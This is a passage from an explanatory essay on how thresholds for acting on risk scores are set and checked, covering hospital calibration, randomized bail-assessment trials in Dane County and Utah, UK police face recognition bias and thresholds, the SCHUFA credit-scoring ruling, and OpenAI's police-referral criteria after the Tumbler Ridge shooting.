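Hegazy and colleagues suggest checking the quantity that the user cares about, which for the hospital is the loss from its own policy. The hospital would use the scores to predict the loss for each case, sort the cases by predicted loss, and find the range where the actual loss differs most from the prediction, after allowing for how many cases fall in it. Looking at the worst range prevents an underestimate for some patients from cancelling an overestimate for others. This check would detect the problem at the clinic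 with a 5% base rate, but not the problem with the model that gave 0.30 to two very different halves, because that model predicts its users' losses correctly.

To find such a difference, the hospital has to compare outcomes within groups that its staff have reason to think differ, such as women whose relatives had cancer young. It should repeat the checks when its patients, its software or the wording of a prompt changes.

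If every reasonable model and reference class puts a patient's risk above the treatment threshold of 0.20, the doctor can treat her without knowing which figure is right. If some put it below, more information may be worth getting. In the example of the 1,000 people, a test that showed which half a patient belonged to would reduce the average loss by 0.25 per patient, where an unnecessary treatment counts as a loss of 1. The doctor should therefore order the test if its cost and inconvenience together count as a loss of less than 0.25.

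## Whether people decide well when they are given a score

Even when a hospital has good evidence that a model's scores are reliable, its doctors still have to combine each score with what they know about the patient, which is harder than it sounds. Some of the best evidence on how people do this comes from American judges, because researchers have run trials that randomized whether a judge saw a score.

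### Combining a score with other knowledge

Suppose the patient with a score of 0.30, in the clinic where 15% of patients are ill, has a symptom that the model had no data about. Among patients with her score, the symptom is three times as common in those who are ill as in those who are healthy. When her doctor notices it, her odds of illness rise from 3:7 to 9:7, which is a probability of 0.56.

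| What the doctor does | Probability she arrives at | Her choice if the threshold is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Combines the score with the symptom | 0.56 | Treat |
| Relies on the score alone | 0.30 | Do not treat |
| Ignores the score and combines the symptom with the 15% base rate | 0.35 | Do not treat |

If the model had already used the symptom, the right answer would be 0.30, and a doctor who adjusted for it again would count it twice and get 0.56. So she needs to know what information the model used as well as the score.

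Agreement between the doctor and the model is also hard to interpret. Suppose she estimates the patient's risk at 0.30 and then sees that the model also gives 0.30. If both estimates rest on the same X-ray, she should stay at 0.30. But suppose hers rests on a physical examination and the model's on a blood test, and the two results are related only through the disease. Each result then separately multiplies the odds by about 2.4, and together they raise the probability from the usual 0.15 to 0.51. If she averaged the two estimates, she would stay at 0.30.

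A model can therefore predict well without improving anyone's decisions. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, separates three questions: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what judges do when they have it. The review finds large gaps in what researchers know about the third question. It concludes from the available evidence that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

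### The Public Safety Assessment in Dane County

Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when they decide whether to release someone after an arrest. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history to grade, from 1 to 6, the risk that he will miss a court date and the risk that he will commit a new crime. It also adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. The grades aren't probabilities, so a judge can't compare a 4 with the threshold a/(a + b).

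A separate formula, the Decision-Making Framework, turns the grades into a recommendation. The grades mean the same thing everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own framework, which reflects its resources and how much misbehaviour it will tolerate. This is partly the division of labour that Jeffrey and Harrell wanted, since the people who build the score leave others to weigh the losses. But local officials weigh them in advance for all defendants, and the judge receives their recommendation along with the grades.

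*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering 1,891 first arrests. Judges saw the PSA in a randomly selected half of the cases. In each case, the judge chose between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The researchers counted two kinds of mistake: imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime.

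Nobody can observe the first kind directly, because nobody knows what the people with cash bail would have done without it. Random assignment makes a comparison possible anyway. Let q be the number of people in a group who would offend on a signature bond. If C people get cash bail and M people offend on a signature bond, then q − M of those with cash bail would have offended too, and for the other C − (q − M) the bail was unnecessary. The total number of mistakes is

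M + C − (q − M) = 2M + C − q.

Nobody knows q, the number of defendants who would offend if released. But defendants were assigned to the two groups at random, so q should be about the same in both, and it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's total mistakes from the other's. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Judges without the score impose cash bail on 250 and release 150 who offend, while judges with the score impose it on 260 and release 140 who offend. The totals are 550 − q and 540 − q, so the score prevented 10 mistakes, whatever q is.

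In the trial, the PSA left the judges' error rate unchanged. Judges made the choice it recommended in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't. They used cash bail about as often with the PSA (25.6% of cases) as without it (25.2%).

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA automatically would have led to significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the judges made, largely because the PSA would have recommended cash bail for people who didn't need it. No court in the trial did this, so the researchers had to calculate the best and worst results it could have had.

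The figures for judges who did not see the PSA show how such limits can be informative. These judges disagreed with its recommendation in 284 of 943 cases. In 195 of the 284, they released someone for whom it recommended cash bail, so the researchers know whether that person offended. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the 195 did. The PSA was then right in 40 of these cases and the judges in 155. In the other 89 cases, the judges imposed cash bail against the recommendation, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had followed it. Even if the PSA was right in all 89, it was right in 129 of the 284 cases, compared with 155 for the judges.

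This conclusion depends on the loss assigned to each kind of mistake. If releasing someone who offends is five times as bad as imposing unnecessary bail, the judges' 40 mistakes in the illustration count as 200, while the PSA's 155 still count as 155. Whether the judges or the PSA did better would then depend on the 89 unobserved cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it too classified defendants less accurately than the judge did. The model dates from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

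An average effect near zero can also hide changes that cancel out. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), likewise found little overall effect on decisions. But it found some signs that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores, with no substantial change in racial differences. Both analyses used incomplete data, so the result for men and women is worth rechecking when the full data are available.

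### The same score in Utah

A second trial had a different result. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah, where judges make the first decision about bail without a hearing. They read the charges and the arresting officer's sworn account, and may search for the defendant's criminal record, but they do not hear from the defendant or from lawyers on either side.

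The table compares the two trials, using shares calculated from the published counts and percentages. "Release" means the judge didn't require cash bail, although some of these defendants stayed in jail for other reasons.

| | Dane County, judge without PSA | Dane County, judge with PSA | Utah, judge without PSA | Utah, judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release | 63.5% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 64.1% |
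| Judge chose release | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Judge's choice matched the PSA's | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

The PSA recommended release for about two thirds of defendants in both places. The judges differed so much that it was harsher than those in Dane County and far more lenient than those in Utah. Seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by about six percentage points in both trials. In Utah this meant more releases, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But judges there who saw the PSA still imposed cash bail against its recommendation in 46.1% of all cases.

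The judges may have had good reasons. An officer's account of an arrest can describe a threat or an injury that the PSA leaves out. Or the judges may have thought the framework allowed too much risk, which is a disagreement about losses, not probabilities. The trial can't distinguish these explanations from plain distrust of the score.

The extra releases did not clearly lead to more crime. Imai and colleagues give separate rearrest rates for each type of case. Combined, these come to about 16.3% of defendants rearrested within two years when the judge had no PSA and 17.1% when the judge had one. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

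Whether the judges decided better with the PSA therefore depends largely on how bad it is to impose cash bail. Imai and colleagues calculated the results for many combinations of losses. When they assigned a greater loss to cash bail, giving judges the PSA was better under more of the combinations. For some combinations, the data were insufficient to determine whether giving judges the PSA was better.

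Imai and colleagues also argue that a judge, like a doctor, needs to know the effect of acting as well as the risk. For example, a defendant might stay out of trouble if released without bail but not if the judge required cash bail. They propose "triage scores" that account for what would happen under each decision. To estimate these effects, they had to assume that they had seen everything that influenced the judges. This assumption is more believable in Utah than in most courts because they obtained the same papers that the judges read.

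### Rules that would replace the judge

If judges ignore many recommendations, a court might do better to apply a rule automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues reported that machine learning could greatly improve on judges' predictions in bail cases. That claim depends on an estimate of how the defendants whom judges kept in jail would have behaved if released.

Ben-Michael and colleagues describe an approach, used by Kleinberg's group and several others, that relies on differences between judges. Suppose cases reach two judges more or less at random, and one releases 60 of every 100 defendants while the other releases 80. The more lenient judge's results give some idea of how the people whom only the stricter judge detains would have behaved if released. Researchers can then ask whether a rule would have chosen better among them.

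The comparison holds only if the two judges see similar defendants and the records describe those defendants well enough. If a judge jails a man because he threatened a witness in the courtroom, and the threat isn't in the data, a researcher might wrongly treat the man as similar to someone who was released and caused no trouble. The rule also has to be designed for the outcomes the court cares about. A rule that reduces rearrests might be worse at keeping violent people away from their victims, and a judge who accepted more rearrests to prevent violence would look like a poor predictor.

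The Dane County result doesn't refute the claim about machine learning, because the PSA is a simple score with nine inputs and a more flexible model might outperform the same judges. But the trials show that the possible gain from replacing judges is a poor guide to the gain from advising them. If an excellent rule changed only six decisions in every hundred, it would achieve little of what it could if judges had to follow it.

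### Face matches that officers treat as proof

Bail judges seem to give the PSA limited weight, but some British police officers have relied too heavily on face recognition. In a retrospective search, an officer submits an image, such as one from a security camera or phone, and the software lists the most similar faces in a database of custody photographs. According to the British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a trained operator checks the results, and an investigator then reviews any match alongside all the other evidence.

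In November 2025 the home secretary asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use facial recognition searches. The inspectors reported in 2026 that practice often differs from procedure. According to HMICFRS's summary, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, searches can quickly identify suspects and missing people, but some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to confirm a match through further enquiries. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the full report's finding that, in a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the software, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

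The Home Office published a survey of 779 people who use the national database. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Nearly two thirds could not remember any training on face recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the figures may not represent the rest. The investigators who receive the results may know less than the respondents, because most of the existing training is for licensed users of the database.

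The inspectors also found that less experienced investigators were more likely to request searches, so the people who least understand the limits may receive a disproportionate share of the matches.

New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes one possible consequence, the arrest of 26-year-old Alvi Choudhury at home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. He said he had never been there. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against intrusive surveillance, says police held him for nine hours. One case doesn't show how often such arrests happen, and the inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the software's known bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

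Big Brother Watch also says that officers should treat a match as a "probability score". That is safer than treating it as proof, but it is still a misreading because the score measures likeness, not probability.

The operator's check can't replace further enquiries, because the operator, like the classifier, judges likeness. In the first section's example, 1,000 searches, only 10 of them for people in the database, returned about 10 right candidates and 27 wrong ones. If the operator approves 95% of the right candidates and half of the wrong ones, because those also look like the suspect, about 9.5 right and 13.5 wrong candidates remain. An approved match is then right only 41% of the time. If investigators then check where each person was, and this clears 90% of the wrong candidates and none of the right ones, 88% of the remaining matches are right.

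### A tiny error rate and a wrong alert

Officers may also trust an alert too much because of the way a force reports errors. Live face recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people and alerts officers to possible matches. POST, the British Parliament's office for science and technology, reports that the Metropolitan Police's system had a false-positive rate of 0.0003% in 2024–25, and that 10 of its 2,077 alerts, about 0.5%, were wrong.

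Both figures are based on the same ten mistakes. The first is their share of all the faces the cameras scanned, roughly three million, and the second is their share of the alerts, about 0.5%. Someone walking past a camera can use the first figure to judge how likely she is to cause a false alert. An officer deciding whether to stop a person after an alert needs the second, which is more than 1,000 times as high.

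In London the second figure was also low, so an alert was usually right. But a low false-positive rate per face doesn't guarantee that most alerts are right. Suppose the cameras had scanned the same three million faces, including only 10 wanted people, and had recognised all 10. There would still have been about 10 wrong alerts, so about half of all alerts would have been wrong, although the force could still have reported a false-positive rate of 0.0003%. The share of wrong alerts depends on how many wanted people pass the cameras, which can differ greatly between a busy station and a quiet street.

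Neither figure shows how many wanted people the cameras missed, or whether officers would have found the people they caught without them. Comparisons between people and software can mislead in a similar way. Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, told the New Statesman that software made 2,126 of the force's 10,431 identifications from images in the year to March 2025, and people made the other 80%. These figures show that human identification still matters, but not which method was more accurate or how many of the same suspects each would have found. British police request more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year, but HMICFRS inspectors found that forces generally couldn't show that these searches had improved their performance.

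### Training, display and procedure

The inspectors want better guidance and training, especially for investigators. This is sensible because some officers don't know the basic rule, but there is little evidence about how much they would help. Experienced investigators generally understood the limits of a match better, perhaps because they had seen matches turn out to be wrong, and a course might not have the same effect. The Home Office could test this by training a random half of the investigators first and comparing how often each half confirms a match before making an arrest.

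In theory, better displays could help. The PSA's printout lists the nine inputs and the past events behind them, so a careful judge can avoid counting a conviction twice. But the trials compared giving judges the whole printout with giving them nothing, so they can't show whether the list helped. For face matches, a police force could replace the similarity score with the share of similar past matches that were correct. An officer who read "41% of matches like this were correct" would have a number she could combine with other evidence.

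To produce that number, a force has to record what happened after each match, and many don't keep good enough records. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. LBC reports that two forces audited the correct number and ten audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who couldn't open the national database, and 22 sent in incomplete returns or none.

The case for requiring further enquiries is stronger, even without a trial, because it doesn't depend on officers reasoning correctly about probabilities. Even an officer who is certain of a match will discover that the suspect was at work 100 miles away if she has to check before arresting him. But the rule works only if supervisors enforce it, and the inspectors found investigators who had acted on matches without confirming them.

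Courts could also provide a recommendation only in the kinds of case where seeing it reduces a judge's mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to identify these from trial data. They also describe a stricter rule, under which a recommendation overrides the judge only in kinds of case where it would lead to a lower loss even under the worst assumptions about unobserved outcomes. Both methods require someone to specify how bad each error is. A rule that fits one county's judges may also not fit another's, so one learned from the lenient judges of Dane County could be wrong for Utah.

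## Who sets the threshold and who answers for it

It can be hard to find out who chose a threshold and why. When British police raised the threshold for their face searches in 2024 and soon lowered it, the country's data protection regulator didn't hear about the bias behind the change for more than a year. In Germany, a credit agency argued that it made no decisions about borrowers because it only supplied a score.

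### British police raise a threshold and lower it again

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the database's Cognitec software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Drawing on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the order lasted only until the following month.

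The National Physical Laboratory later published detailed results for the same software. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in a test database of about 180,000 photographs, and counted how often the software returned somebody anyway. The last row of the table comes from separate searches for people who were in the database.

| | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
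| Wrong candidate: Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right person found, all groups | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise on these photographs. Compared with 0.80, it nearly eliminates wrong candidates and misses only 1.6 more people in every hundred. Raising it to 0.90 creates a different inequality, because the software then finds 97.9% of the Asian people in the database but only 86.9% of the Black people.

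When police search for an unknown person and the wrong custody photograph comes up, the error harms the person in that photograph. The laboratory estimated that Black women would be 9% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70 if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Black women make up about 1% of those arrests. The test database held equal numbers from all six groups, so their share of wrong top candidates may be lower in real searches.

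The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests, the setting police use finds the right person in over 99% of searches for someone in the database. The laboratory's figures rule out 0.85 and 0.90, so the setting is probably 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

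### Were the lost leads any good?

The forces' complaint was reasonable in principle, since a missed suspect may hurt someone else. But although the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, the published figures don't show how many of the searches that stopped returning anyone had previously found the right person.

Suppose missing the right person is five times as bad as returning a wrong one. If x of the 42 lost results were correct, the higher threshold avoids a loss of 42 − x and adds a loss of 5x. It is better when

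42 − x > 5x, or x < 7.

On that ratio, the forces were right to want the old threshold back if more than seven of the 42 results were correct. If the two errors are equally bad, more than 21 had to be correct. Police could have estimated the number of correct results by following up a sample of old searches.

The laboratory's results can't supply the answer, because its photographs were mostly good, while those in real cases often come from security cameras. Poor images can give a true match a low score, so a high threshold may miss more true matches in practice than it did in the tests. The national database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a stranger who looks similar. In a test of different software, a tenfold increase in the number of stored faces raised the rate of wrong matches from 0.002% to 0.017%.

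Even a good estimate of x wouldn't show whom the errors affect. A threshold could have the lowest total loss and still put Black women under suspicion far more often than white men. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

The Home Office says the software makes no decisions because officers must confirm every match before acting on it. If everyone did this, a low threshold would mainly create extra work for staff. But the inspectors found that some investigators skip this check, so the people who chose the threshold were relying on a safeguard that sometimes failed.

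By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". POST has since linked retrospective face recognition to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

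The police also kept the problem from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law and was in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The ICO's deputy commissioner said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had learned of the bias only the week before, and called this disappointing.

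### A new algorithm and new laws

Better software can reduce both kinds of error at once. The police were using Cognitec software from 2020, which the company has updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought the Idemia algorithm that performed so well in the laboratory's tests. In December 2025 it planned to try the algorithm in police work early in 2026. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports a later plan to make it available to forces in 2027. Big Brother Watch objects that police are still searching "at biased settings".

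Britain has no primary legislation specific to police face recognition. The government plans a law that would require forces to have evidence from independent tests that their software is not biased. It also plans a regulator with the power to pause the software's use.

Since thresholds for different algorithms aren't comparable, a law couldn't sensibly fix one number for every force. For live facial recognition in public places, the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use a threshold of 0.64 with NEC software, while Essex Police chose 55 for Corsight software. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* notes that forces can lower their thresholds without asking a judge, though South Wales requires "a full rationale".

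Essex Police seem to have confused Corsight's scale with NEC's. They said they would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, but Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from tests of NEC's software. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes two later tests of the Corsight software at a threshold of 55. The National Physical Laboratory found that it recognised between 86% and 94% of people on a watchlist, depending on their group. When Cambridge researchers sent paid actors past the police's cameras, it recognised 50.7%. So software that works well in a laboratory may miss half the people on a watchlist in the street at the same threshold.

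### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to banks and other companies. A bank refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms, but it called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

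This is close to what Jeffrey and Harrell recommend, where one party supplies a probability and another chooses what to do. European data protection law treats automated decisions more strictly than other uses of data. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent.

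A German court asked the EU's highest court whether calculating the score was already such a decision. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the answer was yes, as long as the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The judges gave two main arguments:

1. Article 22 doesn't define "decision", and the regulation's preamble uses the word broadly enough to cover calculating someone's creditworthiness. SCHUFA's scoring was automatic. It also affected people significantly, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".
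2. If only the bank made a decision, people would lose the protection that Article 22 is supposed to give. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring, because it would have decided nothing. The bank might have to explain the refusal but usually couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judges' first argument depends on how banks used SCHUFA's scores, which the German court had established as fact, and they did not say that a probability is always a decision. Their second argument is about who can explain a refusal, and it would still have some force if banks relied less on the scores.

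In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but points out an odd consequence. If one bank automatically refuses everyone below a certain score and another treats the score as one factor among several, the same score counts as a decision only at the first bank. SCHUFA has to give people some of the required information before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how each customer will use the score, and those customers may include landlords, employers and insurers as well as banks.

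Genicot suggests that the law could treat every credit agency's score as a decision. He compares this with American law, which requires agencies to disclose people's scores and the main factors that lowered them, however lenders use the scores. Treating every score as a decision would be easier to apply, but it would also impose a decision-maker's duties on agencies whose customers ignored their scores.

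To understand why the bank refused her, OQ would need to know the bank's threshold as well as SCHUFA's method for calculating the score. Suppose 85.96% is her probability of repaying. If the bank loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it should lend when the probability is above 5/6, or about 83%, so it should lend to her. If it loses ten times as much, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%, and it should refuse.

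In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The judges held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. Showing how different personal data would have changed the result might help. An agency that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interest against the customer's.

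In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which organisations may rely on automated decisions. A lender could then use the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. This would make automated refusals easier to justify, though applicants could still contest them.

### Human oversight and its critics

Article 22 protects people partly by giving them the right to have a human review their case. The EU's 2024 AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include most credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to disregard its output or stop it. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to staff with the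 necessary training and authority.

Those duties were to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight and found little evidence that people can do what the policies ask of them. People often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and they may override it when it is right. An agency can then use a poor algorithm on the grounds that a person is supposed to catch its mistakes, and blame that person when the algorithm fails. Green wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight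 works. He also wants the public to have a say in whether agencies use it.

This criticism fits the British case well, because the Home Office cites human review as a reason to keep using software that it knows to be biased. An officer who arrests the wrong person has broken the rule about finding other evidence, while the officials who chose the threshold have followed their own rules.

People do sometimes improve on an algorithm, as the judges in the Dane County bail trial did, and someone who faces a wrongful arrest or refusal needs somebody to complain to. Green's evidence therefore supports testing oversight more than abandoning it, and he would probably agree. The testing should happen before anyone relies on oversight, because a safeguard that exists only in a procedure manual may encourage officials to accept a riskier threshold.

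The SCHUFA ruling partly deals with human oversight that exists in name only. If a bank's clerk approves nearly every refusal the score suggests, the bank may still be drawing strongly on the score. SCHUFA would then owe an explanation even if the clerk signed the refusal letter.

### When an AI company calls the police

AI companies also set thresholds for acting on what people tell their chatbots. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user for conversations about gun violence. In February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, according to the authorities.

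OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister that, after the automated flag, staff reviewed the account to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the user but did not find "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI did not refer the case to the police. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company's standard at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

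About a dozen employees examined the messages and disagreed, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* summarises. Some thought the threat might be real and wanted to inform the Canadian authorities. The company says it has to weigh possible violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause.

Who made the final choice is disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints from people who were at the school. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, denies this. He says that the investigators and the legal department report to him and that public relations played no part.

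OpenAI has since changed its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can make a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the current steps:

1. Classifiers and other automated tools flag a conversation or account.
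2. Trained reviewers read it in context and dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on.
3. For a small number of serious cases, investigators assess the risk using structured criteria.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

This process has at least two thresholds, one for the automated flag and one for the referral. If the flag's threshold is too high, no reviewer sees the case, even if the referral criteria are sensible. O'Leary promised to review the automated thresholds periodically.

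The choice is hard because attacks are rare. Suppose failing to report a future attacker is 10,000 times as bad as sending the police to a harmless person. The company should then report anyone whose probability of carrying out an attack is above about 0.01%. But if it reported 10,000 people right at that threshold, police would visit about 9,999 who would never have attacked anyone. A referral also helps only if the police can act on it. In this case, officers had already been to the user's home several times and had once temporarily removed guns.

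The claim that the new criteria would have caught this account is therefore only weak evidence that they are better, because almost any lower threshold would have caught it. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI would refer and how many of those users turned out to be dangerous.

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year. He has also raised the possibility of a law requiring companies to report threats. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, points out that restricting young people's access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour. For now the courts may provide more of an answer. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times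 UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued OpenAI for failing to warn the police.

### Vendor, institution, user or legislature

Four kinds of people could set these thresholds, and they have different strengths:

| Who sets it | Knowledge of the losses | Accountability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Knows the software well but usually not the people it affects | Mainly to its customers | Same threshold everywhere, even where the losses differ |
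| The institution that uses the software | Can measure errors among its own cases | To regulators, courts and the public, if they know the threshold | Same within the institution but not between institutions |
| The front-line user | Knows most about the individual case | Personally, though nobody else may notice the choice | Lowest, since colleagues may disagree |
| The legislature | Can weigh the interests of everyone affected but knows little about each system | To voters, after public debate | Same for everyone, but slow to change |

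OpenAI builds the system, sets the threshold and decides whether to act. This gives it more information than anyone else has, but Tim Marple, a former member of its investigations team, told Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, SCHUFA knew how it calculated the score and the bank knew the threshold, so neither could fully explain a refusal alone.

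Harrell would let the front-line user choose the threshold, which makes sense for a patient and her doctor because the patient bears most of the harm from either error. In a police search, the officer wants a suspect and a stranger bears much of the harm from a wrong match. An officer who chose her own threshold would have little reason to give enough weight to the stranger's interests. The chiefs' council had a similar problem because the forces that lost leads could complain to it directly, while the people in the custody photographs didn't know anything had changed.

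Leaving the choice to each institution also produces large differences. New Statesman reports that each British force largely decides for itself how to buy, test and use AI tools. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports that five audited forces complied with data protection law to differing degrees. A person's chance of becoming a suspect by mistake shouldn't depend much on which force runs the search. Some variation in thresholds is still reasonable, because a force with better cameras may need a different one.

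One solution is for a legislature to limit the error rate instead of the score, and let each institution find a threshold that meets the limit. For example, a law could require that, for every group, no more than 2% of searches for people who aren't in the database return a wrong candidate. On the laboratory's figures, Cognitec's software would fail at a threshold of 0.80, where the rate for Black women is 9.9%, and pass at 0.85, where it is 1.2%. Each force would have to repeat the test on its own kind of images and a database of realistic size.

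American courts that use the Public Safety Assessment already divide the work similarly. Local officials turn its grades into recommendations, and a judge can reject them. For police searches, the institution would also have to publish its threshold, the error rates for each group and its reasons for any change. Publication would have let the ICO and the elected commissioners question the reversal in 2024, when forces were still arguing about it. Knowing that the threshold is 0.80 or 0.85 would be of little practical help to someone trying to avoid a match, although some police forces might object that publishing it helps criminals.
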